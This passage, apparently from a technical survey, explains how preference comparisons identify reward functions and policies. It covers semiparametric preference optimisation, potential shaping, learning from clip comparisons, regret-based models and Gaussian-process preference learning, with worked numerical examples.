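Ordinary logistic regression can also recover the direction of w when the true curve is not logistic. This requires the average feature difference d among pairs with the same V = w·d to be proportional to V, so that E[d | V] = aV for some fixed vector a. Jointly normal feature differences satisfy this, as do other *elliptical* distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses.

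The reason is short enough to give in full for pairs in random order. Let y be 1 if the user picks the first option. With unlimited data, the logistic estimate v makes the average of (y - σ(v·d))d equal to zero. Try v = cw, a multiple of the true weights. Averaging first over pairs with the same V turns the condition into

a E[(F(V) - σ(cV))V] = 0.

A single number c can now satisfy the equations for all the features. When c is 0, σ(cV) is 1/2, and the expectation is positive because F(V) exceeds 1/2 exactly when V is positive. As c grows, σ(cV) approaches 1 for positive V and 0 for negative V, and the expectation becomes negative unless choices are perfectly consistent. The expectation is therefore zero at some positive c. The logistic likelihood has only one maximum if no feature is redundant, so the estimate is cw, which has the same direction as w.

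Paul Ruud set out conditions of this kind in 1983 but assumed that a suitable c existed. In *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, Chang, Park and Yan (2026) observe that c could in principle have been zero, which would have hidden every effect, or negative, which would have reversed every sign. They prove that c is positive in a more general model that includes an intercept.

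The condition on the features is easy to violate. Suppose each pair differs by one unit of either speed or comfort, but never both. If the true curve is normal and the weights are 0.5 and 2, the choice probabilities are 69.1% and 97.7%. Logistic regression converts these to weights of 0.81 and 3.76, whose ratio is 4.7 instead of 4. Chang and colleagues note that reweighting the observations so that the features look normally distributed can help.

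In *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar condition by using the logistic loss as a smooth substitute for Manski's count of correct predictions. They simulated choices with two normally distributed features. When the sample grew from 250 to 1,000 choices, the typical error in the direction of the weights fell from 21 to 14 degrees for maximum score and from 12 to 6 degrees for logistic regression. The simulated noise was logistic, as logistic regression assumes, but the error also halved with two other smooth losses that did not match the noise.

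### Preference training as a single-index model

A language model's answers have no short list of normally distributed features. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, instead asks whether comparisons can determine the best behaviour for the model when the link is unknown. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay within a fixed distance of the starting model, π₀. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance, the best policy is

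π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and λ, the KL penalty weight, takes whatever positive value uses up the allowed divergence. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when an annotator compares two of them. Let t be the difference between the two responses' log ratios, log(π*/π₀). Their reward difference is λt, and the annotator picks the first response with probability F(λt). Since F is unknown, F(λt) is another unknown curve, G(t).

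This is a *single-index model*, in which the prompt and the responses affect the choice only through the number t. The index corresponds to w·d in the commuter example, and the unknown curve absorbs λ just as it would absorb choice precision. Every candidate policy implies its own index, so the developer can search over policies without fitting a separate reward function. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used training method, does this with a logistic G. Kallus also extends the result to other measures of divergence. The guarantees assume that the network can represent the best policy. If it can't, methods that fit the choices in different ways may produce different policies.

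### What the choices leave open

If an index t fits the choices, so does any increasing transformation of it, m(t), as long as the curve changes to compensate. But transforming the rewards generally changes the best policy, with two exceptions. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the policy unchanged. So does multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, because λ changes in proportion to keep the divergence within its limit.

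For example, take two prompts with two responses each, and a starting model that gives each response half the time. The true reward gaps are 1 and 2, and annotators pick the better responses 73.1% and 88.1% of the time. If the curve is unknown, reward gaps of 1 and 10 fit just as well. Suppose the divergence limit makes λ equal to 1 under the true rewards, so the best policy gives the better responses 73.1% and 88.1% of the time. Under the same limit, a developer who believed the gaps were 1 and 10 would choose a policy that gives them 56.3% and 92.7% of the time, which is too low for the first prompt and too high for the second.

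Three or more responses per prompt remove this freedom if they are varied enough. Let t* be the true index and t another one that fits the choices equally well, so that t* = m(t) for some increasing m. For responses 1, 2 and 3 to the same prompt, differences add up:

t(1,2) + t(2,3) = t(1,3),

and the same holds for t*. If u = t(1,2) and v = t(2,3), then

m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Suppose the responses are varied enough that it holds whenever u, v and u + v are within the range of the index. Setting u and v to zero gives m(0) = 0, and setting v = -u gives m(-u) = -m(u), so it is enough to consider positive values.

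For any positive M in the range, applying the equation repeatedly to k equal parts of M gives m(M/k) = m(M)/k, and adding j of these parts gives m(jM/k) = (j/k)m(M). So m(u) = au whenever u is a rational fraction of M, where a = m(M)/M. Any other u between 0 and M lies between two such fractions that can be as close together as we like. Because m is increasing, m(u) lies between its values at those fractions, so m(u) = au there too. Since M can be any positive number in the range, m only rescales the index, and both indices lead to the same policy.

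Debreu's theorem relies on the same additivity but assumes an unbroken range of options instead of varied responses. Kallus's theorem needs the equation only for small values of v, because larger steps are sums of smaller ones. With two responses per prompt, this argument gives only m(-u) = -m(u), so gaps of 1 and 10 were possible in the example.

Manski's weaker assumption would not determine the best policy when the reward is a neural network. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the signs of the reward differences can determine the direction of the weights. But a neural network can enlarge the reward gap on some prompts and shrink it on others without changing any signs, so the same majority choices could be consistent with different best policies.

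### Training without a known link

Kallus turned three of the older estimators into training methods and compared them with direct preference optimisation, which assumes a logistic link.

| Method | Based on | Simulated policies | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Logistic link | Reward fell as the distortion grew | Reward fell as the distortion grew |
| Profiled | Cosslett, 1983 | Lower reward, but roughly steady | More robust, but noisy |
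| Orthogonalised | Klein and Spady | Highest reward overall | More robust, but noisy |
| Ranking | Han, 1987 | Some protection against small distortions | More robust, and the most stable of the three |

In the first experiment, each context was a list of 20 random numbers, and the policy chose among 10 actions. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true rewards. Kallus trained each policy on 1,000 simulated comparisons and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The link was the average of two steep logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. At s = 0 the link is logistic, and with a reward gap of 0.5 the better action wins 88% of the time. At s = 1.5, the largest distortion, the curve is nearly flat in the middle, so the better action wins only 51% of the time with the same gap, but still wins 94% of the time with a gap of 2.

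All the methods performed well when the link was logistic. We can infer little from the differences at high distortion about whether to use a logistic or a normal curve, because a link with a flat middle departs from the logistic much more than a normal curve does. The differences matter if real annotators are close to indifferent between answers until the gap in quality is large, but simulated choices can't establish whether they are.

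The second experiment used a Qwen3 language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a larger Skywork reward model scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true rewards and simulated choices with the same family of distorted links. He recommends reading the results qualitatively because the experiment had only four repetitions, 25 parameter updates per training run and 64 evaluation prompts.

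The added robustness makes training more complicated. The profiled method alternates between updating the policy and refitting a staircase-shaped curve, whose flat steps give the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Kallus proved that an idealised version converges to the best policy, but not how quickly. The orthogonalised method estimates a smooth curve, and small errors in that curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. However, it cannot distinguish an index from its negative, so the developer has to check the sign against the choices afterwards. Otherwise, training could push the policy towards the lowest reward. In the Qwen3 experiment, both methods needed 5% of the logistic curve mixed in to keep training stable.

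The ranking method avoids estimating a curve, but its guarantee can be much weaker. For one class of flexible policies, halving the bound on the error takes about 16 times as much data with the orthogonalised method and about 4,096 times as much with the ranking method. The ranking guarantee is also for optimising an exact count of correctly ordered pairs of comparisons, which is hard to do. Kallus replaced the count with a logistic loss in both experiments. This made training easier but brought back some of the sensitivity to the link that the method was meant to avoid.

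## From 2000: rewards inferred from comparisons of behaviour

So far, each option has had a single utility. People can also choose between stretches of behaviour, such as two videos of a robot crossing a room. An analyst who wants to train the robot needs to know how much each step contributed, but each choice is a single comparison between videos that contain dozens of steps. Very different step-by-step rewards can therefore explain the same choices.

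At every moment the robot is in some *state*, takes an *action* and arrives in a next state. The reward function r gives a number to each such step. The *return* of a sequence of steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy now gives the robot's action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

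### Many rewards for one behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell tried to infer a reward function from behaviour they assumed to be optimal. They characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, which always include a useless one that is zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the current state, so that an action matters only through where it leads. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to next states that are at least as valuable on average as those any other action leads to. If every reward is zero, all states have the same value, so every policy meets this condition.

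Other reward functions in the set look perfectly sensible. A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had described *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for a state that ends the task. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s' with

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s).

The robot gets a bonus when it enters a state with a high potential and loses it when it leaves. For example, in a chain of three states, the robot can either move on or wait, and the task ends at state 3. Here γ is 0.9 and the potentials of the three states are 0, 10 and 0.

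| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move from 1 to 2 | -1 | -1 + 9 - 0 = 8 |
| Move from 2 to 3 | 10 | 10 + 0 - 10 = 0 |
| Wait in 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in 2 | 0 | 0 + 9 - 10 = -1 |

The original function gives positive reward only for reaching state 3, and the shaped function gives it only for reaching state 2, but moving straight through from state 1 has a return of 8 under both. From state 2, finishing at once has a return of 10 under the original function and 0 under the shaped one. Waiting one step first has returns of 9 and -1, respectively, so finishing at once is better by 1 under both functions.

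This works because the potentials of intermediate states cancel. Over n steps, shaping changes the return by γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term vanishes over a complete run, so all plans from the same state gain or lose the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping from a potential and multiplying all rewards by a positive number can alter the optimal policy. They traced some well-known failures in robot training to bonuses that do not come from a potential. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for entering a room but loses nothing for leaving it may go in and out forever.

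### Training from short clips

Comparisons of behaviour became a practical way to train AI systems with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. Raters watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a pick for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A neural network predicted a reward for every step. If d is the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, the model gave the first clip a probability of

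0.9 σ(d) + 0.05

of winning. The extra terms allow for a rater who answers at random 10% of the time, so no clip can have more than a 95% chance. While the raters worked, the agent kept learning from the current reward estimates and supplied new clips.

The researchers tried eight simulated robotics tasks. With 700 artificial comparisons generated from the true reward, agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually somewhat less efficient, and at worst half as efficient. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent failed to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm. Each human result comes from a single run. The method could also teach behaviour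 for which nobody had written a reward. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 of their own comparisons, in less than an hour.

Some of the successes suggest that the fitted rewards were shaped versions of the true ones. Robots trained with 1,400 artificial comparisons did slightly better than those trained with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to reward any behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards. In Enduro, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, even though the game gives points only for passing.

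### What unlimited comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues, who proposed the test for harmful ambiguity described earlier, worked out which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited comparisons. They model a person who compares returns, and they distinguish complete runs from *fragments*, which can start and stop anywhere. In every row of the table, the comparisons also cannot determine the rewards of steps that can never happen. Comparisons of complete runs also cannot determine the rewards of steps that the robot can never reach from a starting state.

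| Kind of comparison | What else remains open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, all fragments | Nothing | Yes |
| Logistic, complete runs from the start | Shaping, if all starting states have the same potential | Yes |
| Noiseless, all fragments | Scale at least, and in some environments everything except the order and signs of the rewards | Not always |
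| Noiseless, lotteries over complete runs | The same shaping, and scale | Yes |

The chain shows why fragments are more informative than complete runs. Every complete run from state 1 has the same return under both reward functions, so comparing complete runs cannot distinguish the functions. But with β = 1, the log-odds that a person chooses moving from state 1 to state 2 over waiting in state 1 are -1 under the original function and 8 under the shaped one.

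The proof for fragments uses an even simpler comparison, between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The log-odds are then β times the step's reward, so dividing by β gives the reward, including its level. But people can't watch an empty clip, and Christiano's raters compared clips of similar length. If all clips are one step long, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any choice probability.

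Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this constant can change the best policy when the robot's behaviour determines when a task ends. If 2 is added to every reward in the chain, finishing from state 2 has a return of 12, but waiting there forever has a return of 2/(1 - 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is never to finish. In a task that cannot end, the constant is harmless, because adding it is a form of potential shaping. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from all their tasks because an ending can reveal what the task is, but the change also avoided this problem.

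Noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones because, as in Debreu's theorem, choice frequencies also reveal the size of a difference. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action leads to an outcome worth 0, and a risky one leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss worth -10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. Someone who always picks the better outcome makes the same choices in both cases, preferring the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so these choices cannot show which action is better.

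With logistic noise, the two cases give different choice probabilities, but telling them apart can take a huge number of comparisons. If β is 1, the person picks the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons when the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is worth 9. If β is 0.1, the person picks the win 75.0% of the time when it is worth 11 and 71.1% when it is worth 9, and about a thousand comparisons would usually be enough to tell the cases apart. Skalse and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the analyst knows every choice probability exactly.

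They also assume that the analyst knows β. Without it, the rewards are correct only up to a common multiple, which does not change the optimal policy. An incorrect noise model does more harm. Suppose raters answer at random 10% of the time, but the analyst fits a plain logistic curve. True differences in return of 1, 5 and 10 are then estimated as 0.89, 2.82 and 2.94, so the analyst can barely distinguish a clip that is better by 5 from one that is better by 10.

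### Using the reward in a new environment

Developers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that data that depend on the reward only through a *Q-function* give no guarantee for this kind of transfer. A Q-function gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following some policy. It contains only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes.

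Suppose an action leads to a smooth road or a rough one with equal probability, and the true rewards are 4 and 0, which average 2. Rewards of -6 and 10 also average 2, so a person with either reward function would behave the same way. If the action leads to the smooth road 90% of the time in the new environment, its expected reward is 3.6 under the true function and -4.4 under the other.

The second number could have taken any value. One equation fixes the average of the two unknown rewards in the old environment, and another sets their average in the new environment to any chosen value. These equations always have a solution because the probabilities differ between the two environments. The same holds for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

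The theorem covers demonstrations by someone who acts optimally, or by someone whose log-odds of picking one action over another are proportional to the difference in the actions' Q-values, which is the usual model of a noisy expert. It does not cover comparisons of clips by return, because the rater sees which road the robot took. It also requires a reward that can vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute between outcomes.

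Rewards inferred from comparisons of complete runs transfer better, but not perfectly. Shaping remains harmless in the new environment if the discount factor is the same. However, the robot may now be able to reach steps that it could never reach in training, and the comparisons contain no information about the rewards of those steps.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

All the results for comparisons assume that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, which Knox and colleagues call its *partial return*. They doubt that people do this. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car that was about to hit the wall escaping with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

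Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Write V(s) for the expected return of an optimal policy from state s. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, a clip's regret is

V(first state) - (sum of rewards + V(last state)).

A clip's regret is zero if every action is optimal and positive otherwise. The speeding car's regret is high because its last state is much worse than its first. If outcomes are uncertain, the regret of a step is V(s) minus the Q-value of the action, so a bad gamble raises a clip's regret even if the outcome is good. The choice model is still logistic, with log-odds equal to the difference in regret.

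Unlimited comparisons by regret provably determine the set of optimal policies. A clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so these clips beat all others more than half the time. Any reward function that reproduces the choice probabilities must put the same clips at the top, and therefore make the same actions optimal. The proof doesn't depend on noise or a logistic curve, and it holds even if the discount factor is unknown. In contrast, comparisons of one-step clips by partial return reveal nothing about the discount factor. The result for regret rests on the strong assumption that the person can recognise optimal behaviour, which is what the analyst is trying to infer from the choices.

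Regret is closely related to shaping. In the chain, the optimal values of states 1 and 2 are 8 and 10. Using these values as potentials gives a reward of 0 for both moves, -0.8 for waiting in state 1 and -1 for waiting in state 2, which are the negatives of each step's regret, with discounting included. If raters judge one-step clips by regret but the analyst assumes they judge by reward, the fit recovers this shaped reward, up to a constant, instead of the original. Regret also has a disadvantage when the environment changes. It depends on the reward only through Q-functions, so the transfer theorem applies to comparisons by regret but not to comparisons by partial return.

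To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

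| Model | Average loss on held-out choices | Equivalent probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, and the last column converts it to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to participants' responses. The regret model predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could also call two clips the same. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the clip with the greater improvement in V, which supports the idea that people look at where a clip leads.

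The researchers then used the choices to learn reward functions. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with at least 180 or so choices. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. It also did better at every sample size in a further test on 100 artificial versions of the game, but there each model learned from choices it generated itself. The human experiment is more informative, although it tests only one simple game. Its participants learned the rewards and the goal from the researchers, so it can't show how people judge behaviour when the values are their own. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the wording of the question can push people towards judging either decisions or outcomes.

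*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models comparisons without a reward. The log-odds of preferring one sequence to another are a constant times the difference in the log-probabilities of their actions under the policy, so training on the comparisons changes the policy directly. If the policy is that of an expert who balances return against randomness, these log-probabilities are a smoothed version of negative regret, which makes the model closer to regret than to partial return.

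### Preferences and irrationality

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people behave optimally, or optimally apart from some noise. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2023) notes that such simple models will be wrong in most situations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this as a separate problem from many rewards fitting the same behaviour.

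If the model of behaviour is right, more varied observations can help resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for a certain kind of noisy expert, demonstrations under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve it. In the chain, for example, an expert who follows Q-values with β = 1 has log-odds of 0.8 for moving over waiting in state 1 under both reward functions when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, the log-odds are 2 under the original function and 4 under the shaped one.

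This remedy fails if the analyst does not know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The analyst sees only the behaviour. Some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward function, so even knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation does not rule out any reward function. For any policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, there is a reward function under which the policy falls short of the best return by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

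A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They give three absurd explanations that need only a few more instructions than the behaviour itself:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they succeed.
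- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they fail every time.

Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation would be considerably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and one person's view can change with the order of the questions.

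They present this last step as a conjecture, and it is open to challenge because an account of human desires and biases could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. A similar argument would also seem to rule out simplicity as a guide to the laws of physics, since a physicist could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event. Yet simplicity still seems to be a good guide to those laws. The comparison with physics is limited, however, because a strange division between laws and initial conditions can still make correct predictions, whereas a machine that serves someone's preferences acts on the reward part alone and so needs the right division.

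The objection also does not solve a simpler problem. Reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives produces the same behaviour and takes about as long to describe. The logistic model has the same symmetry. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as utilities of 0, -1 and -2 with β = -1, which describe a user who likes A best and tends to pick the worse option. Analysts exclude the second description by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*. Hardly anyone would dispute that β is positive, but choice data cannot confirm it, however many choices are observed.

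## From 2005: learning a function over options never compared

Clips of a robot and answers from a language model come from sets far too large to compare in full, so most of the options a fitted utility function must score have never appeared in a comparison. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, the weights determine those scores. Otherwise, the analyst needs another assumption about how the utilities of different options are related.

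### A prior over functions

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assumed that similar options tend to have similar utilities. Suppose the options are room temperatures. Before seeing any choices, the analyst treats the utilities at any set of temperatures as jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a covariance that falls with distance:

k(x, x') = exp( -(x - x')² / (2ℓ²) ).

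This is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. k is its *kernel*, and ℓ is the *length scale*. If ℓ is 2 degrees, the utilities of temperatures 2 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those of temperatures 6 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.01.

For the choices, Chu and Ghahramani used Thurstone's normal link instead of the logistic one. If the noise in each impression has standard deviation s, the user picks a over b with probability

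Φ( (u(a) - u(b)) / (√2 s) ).

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the recorded choices. The resulting *posterior* distribution isn't normal, so Chu and Ghahramani approximated it in two steps. They first found the most probable utilities, which minimise

-Σ log Φ(z_k) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u,

where z_k is the scaled utility difference in choice k, in favour of the chosen option, and K holds the covariances between all the options in the record. The first term penalises a poor fit to the choices, and the second penalises functions that are improbable under the prior. The sum is convex, so a standard algorithm finds the minimum. They then placed a normal distribution there whose spread matches the curvature of the sum. This is the *Laplace approximation*.

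To predict a choice between two new options, the analyst works out the mean m and variance v of their utility difference under the approximate posterior. The probability of picking the first is

Φ( m / √(2s² + v) ).

A large v, meaning that the difference is uncertain, pulls the prediction towards 50%.

For example, if 2s² is 1 and the user has made only one pick, 20 degrees over 16, the approximation gives a 69% chance of the same pick next time, while an exact calculation gives 72%. They differ because the true posterior is skewed. For this reason, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) recommends sampling from the exact posterior. The older approximation is still in use, for instance in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026).

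### What the choices contribute and what the prior contributes

Suppose the analyst has unlimited choices between 16 and 20 degrees and no other data. The user picks 20 degrees 84.1% of the time, so the utility gap is exactly 1. The table shows what three priors predict from these choices. Under the straight-line prior, utility is a single weight times the temperature.

| Choice | Length scale 2 | Length scale 4 | Straight line |
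|---|---|---|---|
| 20 over 16 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 22 over 20 | 45.3% | 57.6% | 69.1% |
| 30 over 28 | 50.0% | 46.2% | 69.1% |

All three fit the record perfectly, but they disagree about whether the user prefers 22 degrees to 20. More choices between 16 and 20 would not resolve this. With a length scale of 2, the prediction for 28 versus 30 degrees is 50% because no comparison involved temperatures near them, not because the user is known to be indifferent.

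The overall level also comes from the prior. With either length scale, the estimates are 0.5 for 20 degrees and -0.5 for 16, centred on the prior mean of zero. With a length scale of 2, the average of the two utilities has a prior standard deviation of 0.75, which stays the same however many choices are observed, because choices only carry information about the difference between the utilities.

The choices identify the function's amplitude only relative to the noise, because multiplying both the prior's standard deviation and the noise by ten leaves every prediction the same. Similarly, choices in a logistic model identify only the product of weight and choice precision. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that even the ratio of amplitude to noise cannot be identified if the user never makes a mistake, since any increasing transformation of the utilities then fits equally well.

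Chu and Ghahramani fixed the amplitude at 1 and chose the length scale and the noise by maximising the *evidence*, the probability of all the recorded choices averaged over the functions in the prior. This works when the comparisons cover many options. When only one pair has been compared, a longer length scale with less noise can give the same evidence as a shorter length scale with more noise.

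Benavoli and Azzimonti give a fuller version of the example. A simulated user called Alice has three favourite temperatures, depending on whether she is exercising, working or relaxing. After 19 error-free comparisons among temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, none of which involved 18, the model could not determine whether she preferred 20 to 18. After 40 comparisons, which still didn't include that pair, it gave a probability of nearly 1 that she did. It could infer this from the other comparisons only because of the kernel, whose length scale the researchers had set to 1.5 degrees.

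Their tutorial also shows how reusing the same options can mislead. They drew one random disturbance for each temperature, as if a draught had changed how that temperature felt, and generated 80 comparisons from the disturbed utilities. A model that assumed fresh noise in every comparison fitted the disturbances as if they were preferences, and its uncertainty estimates were far too small. More comparisons of the same disturbed options would not have helped.

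Chu and Ghahramani tested their method on five datasets, each with 100 to 1,000 training pairs and 20,000 test pairs. It predicted the wrong option in 12% to 18% of test pairs, compared with 13% to 20% for a support vector machine, and the improvement was statistically significant on three datasets. The preferences came from numerical records such as house prices, so the tests measured how well the method predicts comparisons it has not seen, not whether people have a single smooth utility function. In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022) reject the assumption that one utility function ranks everything and extend the method to preferences that form cycles.

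### Neural networks have priors too

Reward models rarely have an explicit prior, but something has to fill the gaps. In the simplest case, the link is exact. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(x) of features φ that a language model computes, and the developer adds a *weight decay* penalty of (c/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. This is equivalent to assuming that each weight is normal with variance 1/c. The rewards then form a Gaussian process with kernel

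k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x') / c,

and training finds its most probable function. Two answers count as similar if the language model's features for them point in similar directions, whatever the annotators think. When training also changes the features, no formula this simple applies, but the architecture, the starting weights and the decision about when to stop still affect which of the well-fitting functions comes out.

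Reward models depend heavily on this because answers usually outnumber comparisons. If each answer had a separate utility, most pairs of answers would lie in disconnected parts of the comparison graph. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines whether the Bradley-Terry model is sound when comparisons are this sparse, and derives an error bound for rewards that are functions of an answer's features.

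Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the starting model influences reward models in practice. They used reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

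The researchers traced the difference to the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted across data sources and quantities. One-word answers are probably unlike most of the training comparisons, so we would expect the original language model to matter most for them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a milder effect on ordinary answers. Reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

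### How much one choice reveals

More comparisons reduce the prior's influence, but some reduce it much more than others. For the logistic link with β = 1, the second derivative of log σ(z) is -σ(z)(1 - σ(z)). Its absolute value, P(1 - P), is the *Fisher information* about the utility difference from one choice, where P is the probability of picking the better option.

At a difference of 0, the information is 0.25. At a difference of 5, P is 99.3% and the information is 0.0066, about 1/38 as much. Estimating a difference near 0 with a standard error of 0.25 takes 64 choices, while a difference near 5 takes about 2,400. Increasing the difference from 5 to 6 only raises P from 99.3% to 99.8%, so the analyst needs to observe rare mistakes to tell the two apart. A handful of choices is enough to show which option is better, but provides little information about how much better it is.

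Pairs that look evenly matched are not always the best ones to ask about. If utility is a weight w times a feature and the options differ by d on that feature, the information about w is d²P(1 - P). The next table assumes a true weight of 1.

| Feature difference | P | Information about the difference in utility | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
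| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.166 |

When two options have the same feature score, each is equally likely to be chosen whatever the weight, so the choice provides no information about it. The best question for estimating the weight is one where the better option wins about 92% of the time.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this reasoning to the last layer of a reward model. With many features, the information is a matrix, the sum of ddᵀP(1 - P) over the selected pairs, where d is now a list of feature differences. *D-optimality* selects the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of this matrix, which shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights. The true P is unknown, so the rule uses the current model's estimate, and a poor early model can lead to a poor selection of pairs.

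One study compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two methods from classical experimental design gave the best and most stable results. The alternatives included picking the pairs with predicted choice probabilities closest to 50% and picking those with the largest predicted gap. Letting annotators compare answers to different prompts also made labeling significantly more efficient.

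Chu and Ghahramani had already suggested a Bayesian version, in which the next question is the one expected to most reduce the posterior's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. This distinguishes between two reasons for a prediction of 50%. If many comparisons have shown that the user is indifferent, another one adds little. If no comparison has involved options similar to these two, as with 28 and 30 degrees, the answer could be very informative. Choosing questions selectively also has a drawback when the logistic model is wrong, because the best-fitting utilities then depend on how often each pair appears.

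### Do the training comparisons cover the test?

A set of comparisons may be informative overall and still leave some important difference unmeasured. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of *connectivity* to detect this. Take two reward functions f and g that the model could represent. For each pair of answers, f gives one reward gap and g gives another, and the squared difference between those gaps measures how much they disagree. Connectivity is the lowest possible value of

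(average disagreement on training pairs) / (average disagreement on test pairs),

over all choices of f and g. If it is zero, there are reward functions that the training comparisons cannot tell apart, or can barely tell apart, but that give different gaps on the test. If it is small, telling some of them apart takes a lot of data.

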